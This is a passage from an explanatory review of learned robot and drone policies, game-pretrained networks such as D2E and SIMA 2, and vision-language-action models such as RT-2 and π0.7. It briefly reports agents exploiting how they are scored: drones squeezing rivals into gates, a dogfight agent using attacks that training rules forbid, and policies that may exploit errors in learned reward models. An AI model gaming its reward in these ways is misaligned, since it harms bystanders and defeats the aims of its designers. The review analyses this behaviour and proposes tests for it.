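| Blocking a rival at a gate | Pasumarti and colleagues | Being first; nothing for blocking | Yes, in a published example |
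| Flying more safely after a rival crashes | Pasumarti and colleagues | Being first; small penalty for crashing | Yes |
| Overtaking | Geles and colleagues | Progress; small bonus for position | Yes, several times |
| Keeping clear of rivals | Geles and colleagues | Penalties for closeness and collisions | Yes, with one contact in nine races against a person |
| Getting up after a fall | DeepMind's small humanoids | Getting up, as a separate skill | Yes |
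| Anticipating the ball and blocking shots | DeepMind's small humanoids | A few simple rewards for play | Yes |
| Dribbling, shielding and tackling | Skild AI | Scoring, after pretraining on human data | Video of a match, without counts |

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

AI air combat has moved from simulated games to a full-sized aircraft. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered agents that flew a simulated F-16 and fought with guns only. The agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat the other finalists and then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in the simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor would provide.

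Heron's agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. US Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because the two aircraft may collide, so human pilots seldom practise them. The agent learned in a simulation, where a collision would lower its score but not kill anyone.

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, near Edwards Air Force Base in California, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but the Air Force said they had not needed to during the dogfights.

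The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can control a fighter in close combat manoeuvres, but because the Air Force did not announce who won, they don't show that the 5–0 result would hold in the air. To move the agents from the simulator to the aircraft, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the agents had to follow flight-safety rules that the 2020 contest had lacked. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the work to groups of aircraft and to missile combat beyond visual range.

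### Is there any sign of aggression outside the contest?

None of the published results for these machines describes one that kept competing after the contest ended or treated a bystander as a rival. But these experiments would probably not have revealed a broader tendency to compete even if training had produced one. The racing policies take in the positions of gates and, at most, of other drones. A person who walked onto the track would not appear in their inputs, so the drone could hit that person but could hardly treat them as a rival. Engineers also start the policy when the race begins and stop it afterwards.

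In these results, aggression within a contest depended closely on how the designers kept score. Pasumarti and colleagues penalised their drones lightly for minor contact and not at all for causing a rival to crash, and a drone learned to squeeze its rival into a gate. Geles and colleagues varied the weight of their penalty for closeness in simulation, and a higher weight made the flying safer but slower. Heron's agent fits the pattern, since the 2020 contest permitted attacks that Air Force training rules prohibit. In all of these cases the agent did what its training rewarded, so none is an example of goal misgeneralisation.

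Pasumarti and colleagues came closest to a relevant test when they flew their policy against a crashed drone. The policy flew less aggressively, which suggests that its aggression was a response to a live competitor and not a fixed habit. But it had met crashed rivals many times in training, where flying carefully after a rival crashed earned more reward. A proper test would use a situation that training never covered. An experimenter could send a drone that was clearly not racing across the track, see whether the policy blocked it, gave way or ignored it, and then repeat the trial with a policy trained alone. None of these projects appears to have tried this, either in simulation or on hardware.

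Football makes the question more practical, because the robot is heavier and people might join in. A learned habit of tackling would be enough to make the robot tackle a child who reached for the ball, if its perception put the child in the same category as the robots it had trained against. Skild says it is extending self-play to everyday tasks, and raises the possibility of far longer training in virtual factories and homes. The other agents in those settings would mostly be people, so testing the robot with someone who isn't competing would matter much more than its score.

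### What air combat implies for deliberate military use

The deliberate version of the risk requires the skill to work in a physical machine, whether or not the machine has a goal of its own. The X-62A flights largely established that the skill does transfer for close manoeuvring between aircraft. An air force can train a policy in simulated combat, correct it over a series of flights, and have it manoeuvre a fighter against a human pilot.

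The restraint in those flights came from the safety pilots, the training rules and the absence of live weapons, not from the learned tactics. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, and an operator who wants to attack has no reason to keep rules written to protect the other side in an exercise. Good behaviour in the X-62A is evidence that engineers can limit such an agent when they want to, but not that the limits would stay in place if a user wanted to remove them.

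Small drones may matter more, because they are cheap. Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, call the Delft victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. Military interest is evident. DARPA helped pay for the work of Pasumarti and colleagues, and the January 2026 final took place alongside a defence exhibition. Geles and colleagues discourage any use of their methods that could harm people, but their statement does not bind readers.

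A racing drone knows the course in advance and looks for gates of a standard size and shape. It does not have to find a hidden target, tell a soldier from a farmer or cope with jamming, and the drones with the most developed tactics depended on cameras fixed around a hall. These gaps are serious obstacles to a drone that chooses its own targets, but much smaller ones when a person picks the target and the policy only has to reach it. The Delft drone has already flown fast through a cluttered space with one camera and a small onboard computer.

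## Does playing video games teach a network anything a robot can use?

A network trained on a commercial video game outputs key presses, so it can't be copied directly to a robot, unlike the policies of the football robots and racing drones. Engineers have to give it new outputs and train it further on robot data. To tell whether the games helped, they also need to compare it with a network that had the same robot training but no game training, and few teams have done this.

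### From Doom to a wheeled robot

In an early attempt, *From Video Game to Real Robot*, Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) used the 1993 shooting game Doom to train an agent on a task without shooting. The agent started in the middle of a bare room, facing a random direction, and had to reach a red pillar. It got a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for running out of time. It received an 80-by-60-pixel image and had four actions: forward, backward, turn left and turn right. The team varied the wall textures, the field of view and the player's height during training so that the network might later work with a real camera.

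The robot, a TurtleBot 3, moves at whatever speed and rate of turn its software sets. An engineer can correct for a robot that turns more slowly than the game character, but none of the network's four outputs produces a gentle curve. The team therefore defined 24 new actions, each combining a speed with a rate of turn. They replaced the network's last layer with one that had random weights and froze the earlier layers, so only the new layer could learn.

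The team first tried the method between two versions of the game with different textures and controls. It succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time with each of three starting networks, after 15,000 to 20,000 steps of practice. A network trained from scratch did as well but needed 30,000 to 40,000 steps. When the team let all the weights change, two of the three networks ended with success rates below 60 per cent, presumably because the new training overwrote what they had learned.

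The team made two training runs on the robot, each lasting four to five hours. One produced a policy that reached the pillar in 80 per cent of attempts, although it kept reversing away from it. The other produced a policy that reached the pillar every time. The frozen layers had learned only from Doom, so the robot was using features from the game. But finding a red pillar in a plain room is a very easy visual task, and nobody trained the robot from scratch to measure how much time the game had saved. The robot also received a reward for reaching the pillar, so it learned the goal again, along with the controls, in the second round of training.

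### Guessing which keys a player pressed

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with far more data. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month, using software that stored the screen and the time of every key press and mouse movement. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people and a year to collect. The team used 259 of the recorded hours for training, from 20 games that included Minecraft, Stardew Valley and Euro Truck Simulator 2.

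The internet holds vastly more gameplay video, but it doesn't record what the players pressed. To fill in the missing actions, the team trained an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that works out an action from its effects. An ordinary policy estimates

P( action at time t | screen up to t, earlier actions )

whereas the inverse dynamics model estimates

P( action at time t | screen up to t + 0.1 seconds, earlier actions )

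The extra tenth of a second makes the problem much easier, because if the view swings left in the next few frames, the player has almost certainly moved the mouse left. The correlation between the guessed and actual sideways mouse movements was 0.80 with the extra tenth of a second and 0.11 without it. The model then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube videos of the same 20 games.

It is hard to establish how accurate the guessed key presses were. Choi and colleagues report an average keyboard accuracy of about 73 per cent over six games. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, rescored the public version of the model in 50-millisecond slices. It scored 16 per cent when they counted only slices with a real or guessed key event, and 70 per cent when they also counted slices with neither. They do not say which method produced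 the original figure.

Choi and colleagues used the recordings to train InternVL3-1B, a billion-parameter network already trained on images and text. It first learned to predict what the players would do next, this time without being shown what happened afterward. The team then added robot outputs and trained it on robot demonstrations, making it a small vision-language-action model. For comparison, they gave the original InternVL3-1B the same robot training without the game training.

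### What the games added in simulation

Their main test was LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects as instructed. The network that had not trained on games succeeded in 84.8 per cent of episodes, and the one trained on the human recordings in 96.6 per cent. Adding the YouTube videos, with their guessed key presses, reduced success to 92.2 per cent. Choi and colleagues suggest that precise examples matter more than quantity when a robot handles objects. Errors in the guessed key presses could also explain the drop.

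Most of the gain from the human recordings came from one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, called Long, in which the arm typically has to deal with two objects in turn. Success there rose from 54.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the other three groups rose by between 1.4 and 5 points. The robot training lasted only a tenth as long as in the recipe the team had adapted. On some tasks, the network that had not trained on games made little progress for about the first thousand steps, while the game-trained network improved at once. Choi and colleagues conclude that the games gave it more suitable representations. The games may also have given it a head start that longer robot training would have made unnecessary. Training both networks for the full length would help to distinguish the two explanations.

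Navigation showed the opposite pattern. In a simulated benchmark called CANVAS, the network succeeded in 75.3 per cent of cases both without games and with the human recordings. Adding the guessed labels raised this to 83.3 per cent. Compared with the network without games, the improvement came entirely from two of the five simulated places, an orchard and a pavement. In the orchard, when the instructions were misleading, success rose from 53 to 87 per cent. The team's explanation is that rough labels are good enough for navigation because it depends more on high-level planning than on precise movement. That is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

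### Twenty-one successes against twenty-four

Only one of the D2E experiments used a physical robot. An SO-101 tabletop arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box in front of a green screen. The team trained each policy on 208 demonstrations. The game-trained policy succeeded in 24 of 30 trials (80 per cent), and the one without game training succeeded in 21 of 30 (70 per cent).

Suppose the games made no difference. Between them, the two policies failed 15 times in 60 trials, and luck alone decided how those failures fell. The probability that one policy would get exactly k of them is

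C(30, k) · C(30, 15 − k) / C(60, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The actual split was nine to six. Adding up the probabilities of all splits at least that uneven, in either direction, gives 0.55. So even if the games were useless, more than half of such experiments would produce a gap of three successes or more.

The result is about as compatible with harm as with a large benefit. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the effect of the games runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 32. If the true success rates were 70 and 80 per cent, the team would have needed nearly 300 trials of each policy for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The version trained with guessed labels also succeeded 24 times, which strengthens the evidence a little, but chance could still easily explain the difference between the two game-trained versions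 combined and the other policy. There is also some doubt about the number of trials, because the paper describes the 30 as two at each of five cube positions, which would make ten.

Choi and colleagues write that their pretraining "transfers effectively to real-world hardware". The experiment is too small to support that claim, but it shows that a game-trained network can learn to control a real robot arm. They acknowledge that testing on a single task is a limitation.

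### A second team gets a different pattern

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported a larger test, again in simulation. They used 223 hours of the D2E recordings, without the guessed labels, and started from InternVLA-A1.5, a model already designed to control robots. The model learned to use one second of play to predict the player's key presses and mouse movements over the next second and what the screen would show. The team trained the screen predictions by passing them to a video-generating model with frozen weights and using the errors in the resulting video as the training signal. They hid the player's upcoming key presses from the part that predicted the screen, since a robot would not have that information. After 12,400 updates, they switched back to the robot's outputs and trained the model on LIBERO.

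Over 2,000 simulated episodes, the success rate rose from 85.90 per cent without the games to 90.55 per cent with them. With that many episodes, luck within individual episodes probably doesn't explain the gain. But each team made only one training run per condition in each group of tasks, and another run from a different random start might have given a different score.

The table compares both teams' success rates on LIBERO, in per cent.

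| Task group | Choi and colleagues, no games | Human recordings | Guessed labels added | Zhou and colleagues, no games | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (same objects, new layouts) | 94.4 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 83.4 | 92.6 |
| Object (different objects) | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 92.0 | 98.8 |
| Goal (different instructions) | 93.6 | 98.6 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Long (several steps) | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
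| All | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 90.6 |

Performance on the Long tasks improved greatly in the first study but barely in the second, where the gains came from tasks with new layouts and objects. If playing games taught a network to carry out long sequences of actions, the Long tasks should have improved clearly in both. The studies used different base models and training recipes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that training on games made up for whatever each base model lacked.

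The results for individual tasks are more puzzling. The game-trained model did better than the other model on 24 of the 40 tasks, worse on 10 and the same on 6. It put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, compared with 14 for the other model. It also succeeded more often at putting alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket (47 times to 35), but less often when the items were alphabet soup and tomato sauce (24 to 42). It is hard to see what a model could learn from Minecraft or Counter-Strike that would help with cream cheese but hurt with tomato sauce. Differences this large in both directions may partly reflect the variation that comes with retraining any network.

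Zhou and colleagues also point out that their comparison does not control for extra training. The game-trained model had 12,400 more updates than the other, and updates on something else might have helped too. One control would be to train for the same number of extra updates on more robot data. Another would be to keep the game videos but shuffle the key presses, so that they no longer matched what happened on screen. If the robot did equally well with shuffled key presses, the benefit would have come mostly from watching games rather than playing them.

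### SIMA 2 and the hope of a robot

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is the best-known game-trained agent developed with robots in mind. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, followed short commands, such as going to a campfire, in several 3D games. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's general-purpose model. The agent sees the game's video but gets no hidden information from the game. It writes its actions as text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements.

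Training began with recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its ability to reason and talk. Players rarely explain themselves, so a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of recordings. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task had a starting point, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

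SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the worlds where it had trained. It also did better in two games it had never seen. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with 2 for SIMA 1, and it outperformed SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game. People also found these tasks difficult. Those who had played other games but not these two succeeded on their first attempt at about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of the ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 could also find its way to named landmarks in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates surroundings as the agent moves through them.

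SIMA 2 could then practise in ASKA without human examples. One Gemini model set tasks, and another scored videos of the agent's attempts out of 100. The team used these scores for further training. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all of them. The same model gave the scores used in training and the final scores, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that model scores highly. The agent's progress through the game is better evidence, because after practising on tasks that Gemini set, it built a shelter within an hour.

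Game training clearly helped Gemini. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent. But a general-purpose model can also get far in a game by writing programs instead of pressing keys. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four coding agents, none of them built for Minecraft, that controlled players through a software library. They kept to one plan for more than a day, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the game's final dragon after 27 hours. SIMA 2's game training seems to have mattered most for turning what is on the screen into the right key presses at the right moment, and a robot has the least direct use for that skill.

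Frederic Besse of DeepMind made a similar division, telling reporters that a robot needs a high-level understanding of the world and of what to do, and, separately, control of its joints and wheels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He described agents inside robots as the endgame for SIMA 2. The article adds that the agent's skills could "easily" move to a factory or warehouse, but no experiment supports that.

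The SIMA Team's own paper more cautiously calls the Genie 3 results a proof of concept for more realistic settings. It mentions that an agent might eventually control a real robot by keyboard and mouse, which would resolve the mismatch by giving the robot a game's controls. People already drive wheeled robots with arrow keys, so a first experiment would not be difficult. The paper contains no such test, and DeepMind does not appear to have published one since.

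In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a vision-language-action model for robots that adapts to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data. SIMA 2 and the company's robot models both build on Gemini, so an ability they share could come from Gemini's general training, and crediting the games with it would be a mistake.

### Bigger collections of play

Other developers have far more gameplay data than the D2E team. But the gain from NVIDIA's NitroGen, for example, was in unfamiliar games, and nobody can predict from it how much a robot would improve.

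General Intuition gets its data from Medal, a service for recording and sharing game clips. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million players a month and expects to collect three billion clips a year. OpenAI had earlier bid $500 million for the data, according to Dina's *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026). By September 2026 General Intuition was starting to make its models available, according to Takahashi's *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (2026). The valuation and OpenAI's bid show that investors expect the data to be valuable. Comparing a robot's success rate with and without training on the clips, preferably over several hundred trials on hardware, would test whether they are right.

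More data may not settle whether gameplay helps robots. In D2E, an extra thousand hours of gameplay improved navigation but made object handling worse, so the benefit probably depends on label quality and the robot's task as well as the amount of play.

### What the robot keeps from the game

A network can plausibly learn useful visual skills from games, such as picking out objects and judging where they are from a moving viewpoint. It can plausibly also learn control in a loose sense, meaning how the view changes after an action and which step to take next. Neither includes how hard to grip a cube or how far to turn a wrist. In all the robot experiments described here, the system learned those details, and how to connect the network's features to the motors, from practice on the robot or from demonstrations.

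None of the studies tested whether a goal carried over as well. The question is reasonable for D2E because five first-person shooters supplied about a quarter of the 259 hours. There are reasons to expect little transfer of goals from those games. The network learned by imitation, without any reward for killing opponents, and the mouse button that fires a gun corresponds to none of the arm's outputs. The robot demonstrations then trained the network to do something else. Still, a network could keep a tendency to single out human figures and move towards them, and a test with a cube and a box in front of a green screen would not reveal it.

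Such a habit would be fairly easy to look for. An experimenter could train one network on shooting games and another on farming games, train both on the same robot demonstrations, and then put a doll on the table next to the cube. If the arm controlled by the first network reached for the doll more often, the experimenter would still have to find out whether the network was pursuing an aim or had only learned to notice people.

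## What do foundation models add to robots?

A game-trained network is an unusual starting point for a robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is more often trained first on text and images from the web, so it can recognise a toaster before it has moved an arm. That training helps much less with the movements needed to put a bagel in the toaster.

### From a picture to a movement

Google's RT-2 set the pattern in July 2023. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with models that answer questions about pictures and trained them to also answer what action a robot should take to carry out an instruction. Such models read and write *tokens*, the words, word fragments and numbers that make up their text. The team divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. Each answer is a row of eight numbers: one marks whether the task is finished,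 three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its angle, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. The robot moves, its camera takes another picture, and the software asks the model the same question again.

If we call the numbers n₁ to n₈, the probability of a movement is

P(n₁ | image, instruction) · P(n₂ | image, instruction, n₁) · … · P(n₈ | image, instruction, n₁ … n₇)

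which is how a language model scores any sentence. Training raises this probability for the movements that human operators made, so RT-2 learned by imitation, without a reward. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, reports that people steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. In a test that Lee describes, a can of cola stood near photographs of three celebrities, and the robot moved it to Taylor Swift on request. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the link between her name and her face came from the web.

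The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and sent the robot only one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller and produce smoother movement. Physical Intelligence presented its π0.7 model in April 2026. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a network with about five billion parameters. About four billion are in a network that began as Gemma 3, a Google model for text and images. Another 860 million form an *action expert*, a smaller network that reads the larger one's internal activity and outputs continuous movements instead of tokens.

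The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including frames from the past few seconds, along with the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. It returns 50 steps of movement, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before a new batch replaces the rest.

Different people do the same task differently, which makes their movements awkward to imitate. If half the operators reached round a jug from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average movement would drive the hand into the jug. *Flow matching* avoids this by turning random noise into one complete movement. *π0.5* (2025), on an earlier model in the series, gives the recipe. Take a recorded movement a, some random noise ω and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

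x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

The network receives the mixture x, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ω − a. On the robot, the software starts with pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference a little at a time, in five steps for π0.7. Depending on the noise, the hand passes to the left or right of the jug, but it should seldom hit it.

The prompt for π0.7 also describes how well to do the task. During training, it includes the length of each recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for mistakes. When the robot is running, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. This lets the team train on clumsy and failed attempts without making the robot clumsy.

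### What each kind of data contributes

Brohan and colleagues tested what web data adds by comparing RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier Google model trained on the same robot data but not built on a large vision-language model. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. On instructions that required recognising a symbol or a person, or a little reasoning, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

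RT-1 had only 35 million parameters, so size could explain part of the gap between it and RT-2. In a cleaner test, the five-billion-parameter version of RT-2 was trained without web data, and it performed so poorly that the team did not try the larger version. RT-2 also handled unfamiliar situations better when web data stayed in the mix during robot training, which Brohan and colleagues attributed to the network forgetting less.

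Training on web data gave RT-2 no new movements. It could place an apple on the number 3 even though no demonstration had involved numbers, but it used the picking and placing that operators had shown it.

A robot can learn partly from movement data recorded on other robots. π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, as well as from fixed arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captions and questions from the web. When trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings, it performed much worse in unfamiliar rooms. A model trained on wheeled-robot recordings from the test rooms, but without the other data, also did much worse.

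The team also trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes, keeping the amount of data the same. Results generally improved with more homes, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one that had trained in the test rooms.

π0.7 added recordings of earlier models at work, including specialists that had learned a single task, such as making espresso, by reinforcement learning. Without any of these recordings, the new model did worse on all the tasks in the comparison, particularly in how many it completed per hour. So although π0.7 mostly imitates, some of the behaviour it imitates came from reward.

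Ai and colleagues also trained versions on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. With the quality labels, every addition helped, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without the labels, extra data could make the robot worse at folding. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

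There is less evidence on simulation and human video. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that simulated data improved RT-1. The Allen Institute's arm, whose robot data was all simulated, is still the stronger evidence for simulation. Physical Intelligence reports that as its models grow, they become able to transfer skills from recordings of people. Some of the recordings used for π0.7 showed kitchen appliances similar to those in its tests. This may explain how it managed to use an air fryer, but other data sets also showed similar appliances.

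### Predicting the result of a movement

An ordinary VLA outputs a movement without predicting what the movement will do. A world model makes that prediction, usually as pictures of what the cameras will show. A *world-action model* combines the two. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) defines it as a predictive model that makes the outcomes of actions explicit, so that a robot can use them for planning, checking, control or learning. Where a VLA estimates P(movement | images, instruction), a model that predicts both together estimates

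P(movement, future images | images, instruction)

Foundation models are attractive because they can learn from cheaper data. Dong and colleagues point out that robot demonstrations cost a lot to collect, and that a model can learn how the world moves from video instead.

*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes one such combined model. It represents answers, hand movements and images of future scenes as tokens, and learns to predict the next token, whatever its type. The model averages 72.5 on 28 benchmarks of physical understanding, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. But those benchmarks don't require it to move anything, and its movements and predicted scenes are shown only in selected examples.

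In π0.7, the world model is a separate network that began as a 14-billion-parameter model for generating and editing images. At least every four seconds, it generates a new image of what the cameras should show once the current step is complete. This makes the action expert's task easier, because it only has to find a movement that leads from the current image to the generated one. D2E solved a similar problem when it inferred key presses from gameplay video. The generated images helped the robot follow unusual instructions and fold laundry with unfamiliar arms.

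A policy can also practise inside a world model, as it would in a simulator. In 2022 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a method called DayDreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk without a simulator. The world model learned from the robot's own movements on the floor, and the policy trained on sequences that the world model predicted. The robot started on its back and was walking within an hour. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again. This world model had to predict only one robot on one floor, which is much easier than predicting what happens in a kitchen.

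Rewards are harder to compute when a robot practises in a learned kitchen. A reward program can read a cup's position from a physics simulator, but in a world model, as Dong and colleagues note, the state is only implicit. Something else, often another network, therefore has to score the predicted pictures. The policy may then learn to exploit errors in the pictures or the scores, much as policies in simulators learn to exploit faulty physics.

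### New rooms, new tasks and new bodies

In tests of *π0.5*, robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three homes they had never seen. They put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, often working for two to five minutes, and they succeeded consistently over ten trials of each task. The scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes earned about half the marks. The same model did much worse in the Allen Institute's trials, but the robots, tasks and scoring were different. A developer also has an advantage when testing its own model on its own hardware.

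A robot can have more trouble with a small change to a familiar task than with an unfamiliar room. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of table clearing, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, both π0.5 and its successor π0.6 struggled, because a model that has always seen one thing happen in a scene may ignore the instruction and do it again. π0.7 did much better. It could also return food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing food moved only from the fridge to the microwave, but for that it needed the images generated by the world model.

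This failure resembles the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The instruction and the usual outcome agreed throughout training, so a model could match the recordings either by following instructions or by tidying up in the usual way. It is debatable whether to call the result a goal or a habit, but it came from demonstrations on real robots, with no game involved.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It could do short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, without preparation, but not longer ones. It would have failed if simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses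 the next step, and the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach. Ai and colleagues cannot be certain which tasks are really new, because their large body of training data may include related movements under other labels.

Changing the robot's body is the hardest test, because a longer arm or a different gripper may need a different method. The company had recorded laundry folding mainly on light, two-armed robots and never on its pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. π0.7 still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten experienced operators who knew the light robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e succeeded in 80.6 per cent, though they would presumably have improved with practice. People using the light robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but with the heavy arms the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which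 suits those arms better. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than a sequence of joint positions.

Other results on transfer between robot bodies are less impressive. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that adding data from other robots has often improved little on training with the target robot alone. To give the network something that different bodies have in common, they trained it to predict not just the movement but also the path of the robot's hand across the camera image, a verbal description such as "move left and down", and boxes around the relevant objects.

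They tested this in simulation, with recordings from three kinds of arm and 50 demonstrations on each new one. On three of the four tasks, the extra predictions raised success by 5 points overall when the network had only the new arm's data, by 15 points when it also had 900 demonstrations per task from other arms, and by 19 points when it had 3,000. The fourth task, turning on a tap, showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because taps vary less. An arm whose gripper was not in the earlier data still did much worse without data of its own than with it. On real robots whose training began in simulation, the extra predictions improved progress through the tasks by 28 per cent.

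Most developers therefore still expect to adapt a model to each robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that adapting to a new two-armed body typically takes fewer than 200 examples, but gives no success rates. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to customers, who upload their own recordings and fine-tune a model for their own machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A few hundred examples is a small amount of data for a factory, but a model that needs them is still some way from working on any robot without further training.

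### Which part of the robot makes the decisions?

A current robot may run several networks trained in quite different ways. A planner works out the steps of an errand. Google's planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu call a "high-level brain" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It talks to people, can search the web, and leaves the movements to a VLA. A humanoid may have another network below the VLA. In *CLIFT* (2026), the VLA sets the positions of the arms and hands and the walking speed and direction, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning keeps the robot upright. That VLA is Google's on-device model, whose current version is based on Gemma, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

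On a robot like this, the balance controller has the most trial-and-error training, but it only follows commands for speed and posture. It could carry over a bad habit, such as stamping, but its inputs don't allow it to recognise an enemy or a prize. A goal that lasted for a whole errand would more plausibly belong to the part that plans. π0.5 separates planning from movement unusually clearly. The model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses a movement using only that instruction and the camera images. The same network performs both steps, but the overall task is not an input to the second.

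The planning part learned mainly from text and images, which makes it much closer to the pretrained model in Ngo's later paper with Chan and Mindermann than to the agent trained in a simulated world that he considered in 2020. Ai and colleagues list no video games among the training sources for π0.7. Gemma's web training very probably included writing about games, and a developer could add gameplay, as DeepMind did when it trained SIMA 2. Even then, games would be only one of many sources of training data. If such a robot behaved badly, an investigator would have little reason to suspect the games before the web text, the human demonstrations or the instruction it had just received.

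This makes one route to an unwanted goal less likely but does not make the robot safer overall. A planner that can tell Taylor Swift from Tom Cruise can represent particular people, which the football and racing policies could not do, so it could have a goal that concerns people. Better instruction-following also helps anyone who wants to cause harm, because a robot that will throw clean dishes in the bin on request is not stopped by any understanding of what dishes are for. Google's response is to make the planner refuse unsafe actions. Parada introduces the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which measures whether the planner does this and whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain, but the announcement gives no scores.

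## Can a general-purpose model control a robot without robot training?

In July 2026, general-purpose models still mostly could not control a robot without robot training. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models control a simulated arm in a kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models chose every movement of the gripper. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the task in 5.5 per cent of attempts, and many models never completed one.

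OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, which developers had trained for robots. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.3 per cent. The result depended heavily on the model. With the same software connecting model and robot, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 per cent of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9 per cent. Astra had one advantage over the trained policies, because its prompt described each task and how the benchmark scores it.

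"Without robot training" has a narrow meaning in these tests. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune the model, and they allowed no learned policy between the model and the motors. Neither rule excludes robotics training by the company before release, and Dong and colleagues point out that Astra's undisclosed training may have ended with a dedicated robotics stage. Berman and colleagues describe Anthropic's July models as having no robotics training, but warn that textbook control problems are common in the text such models learn from.

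### One turn of the loop

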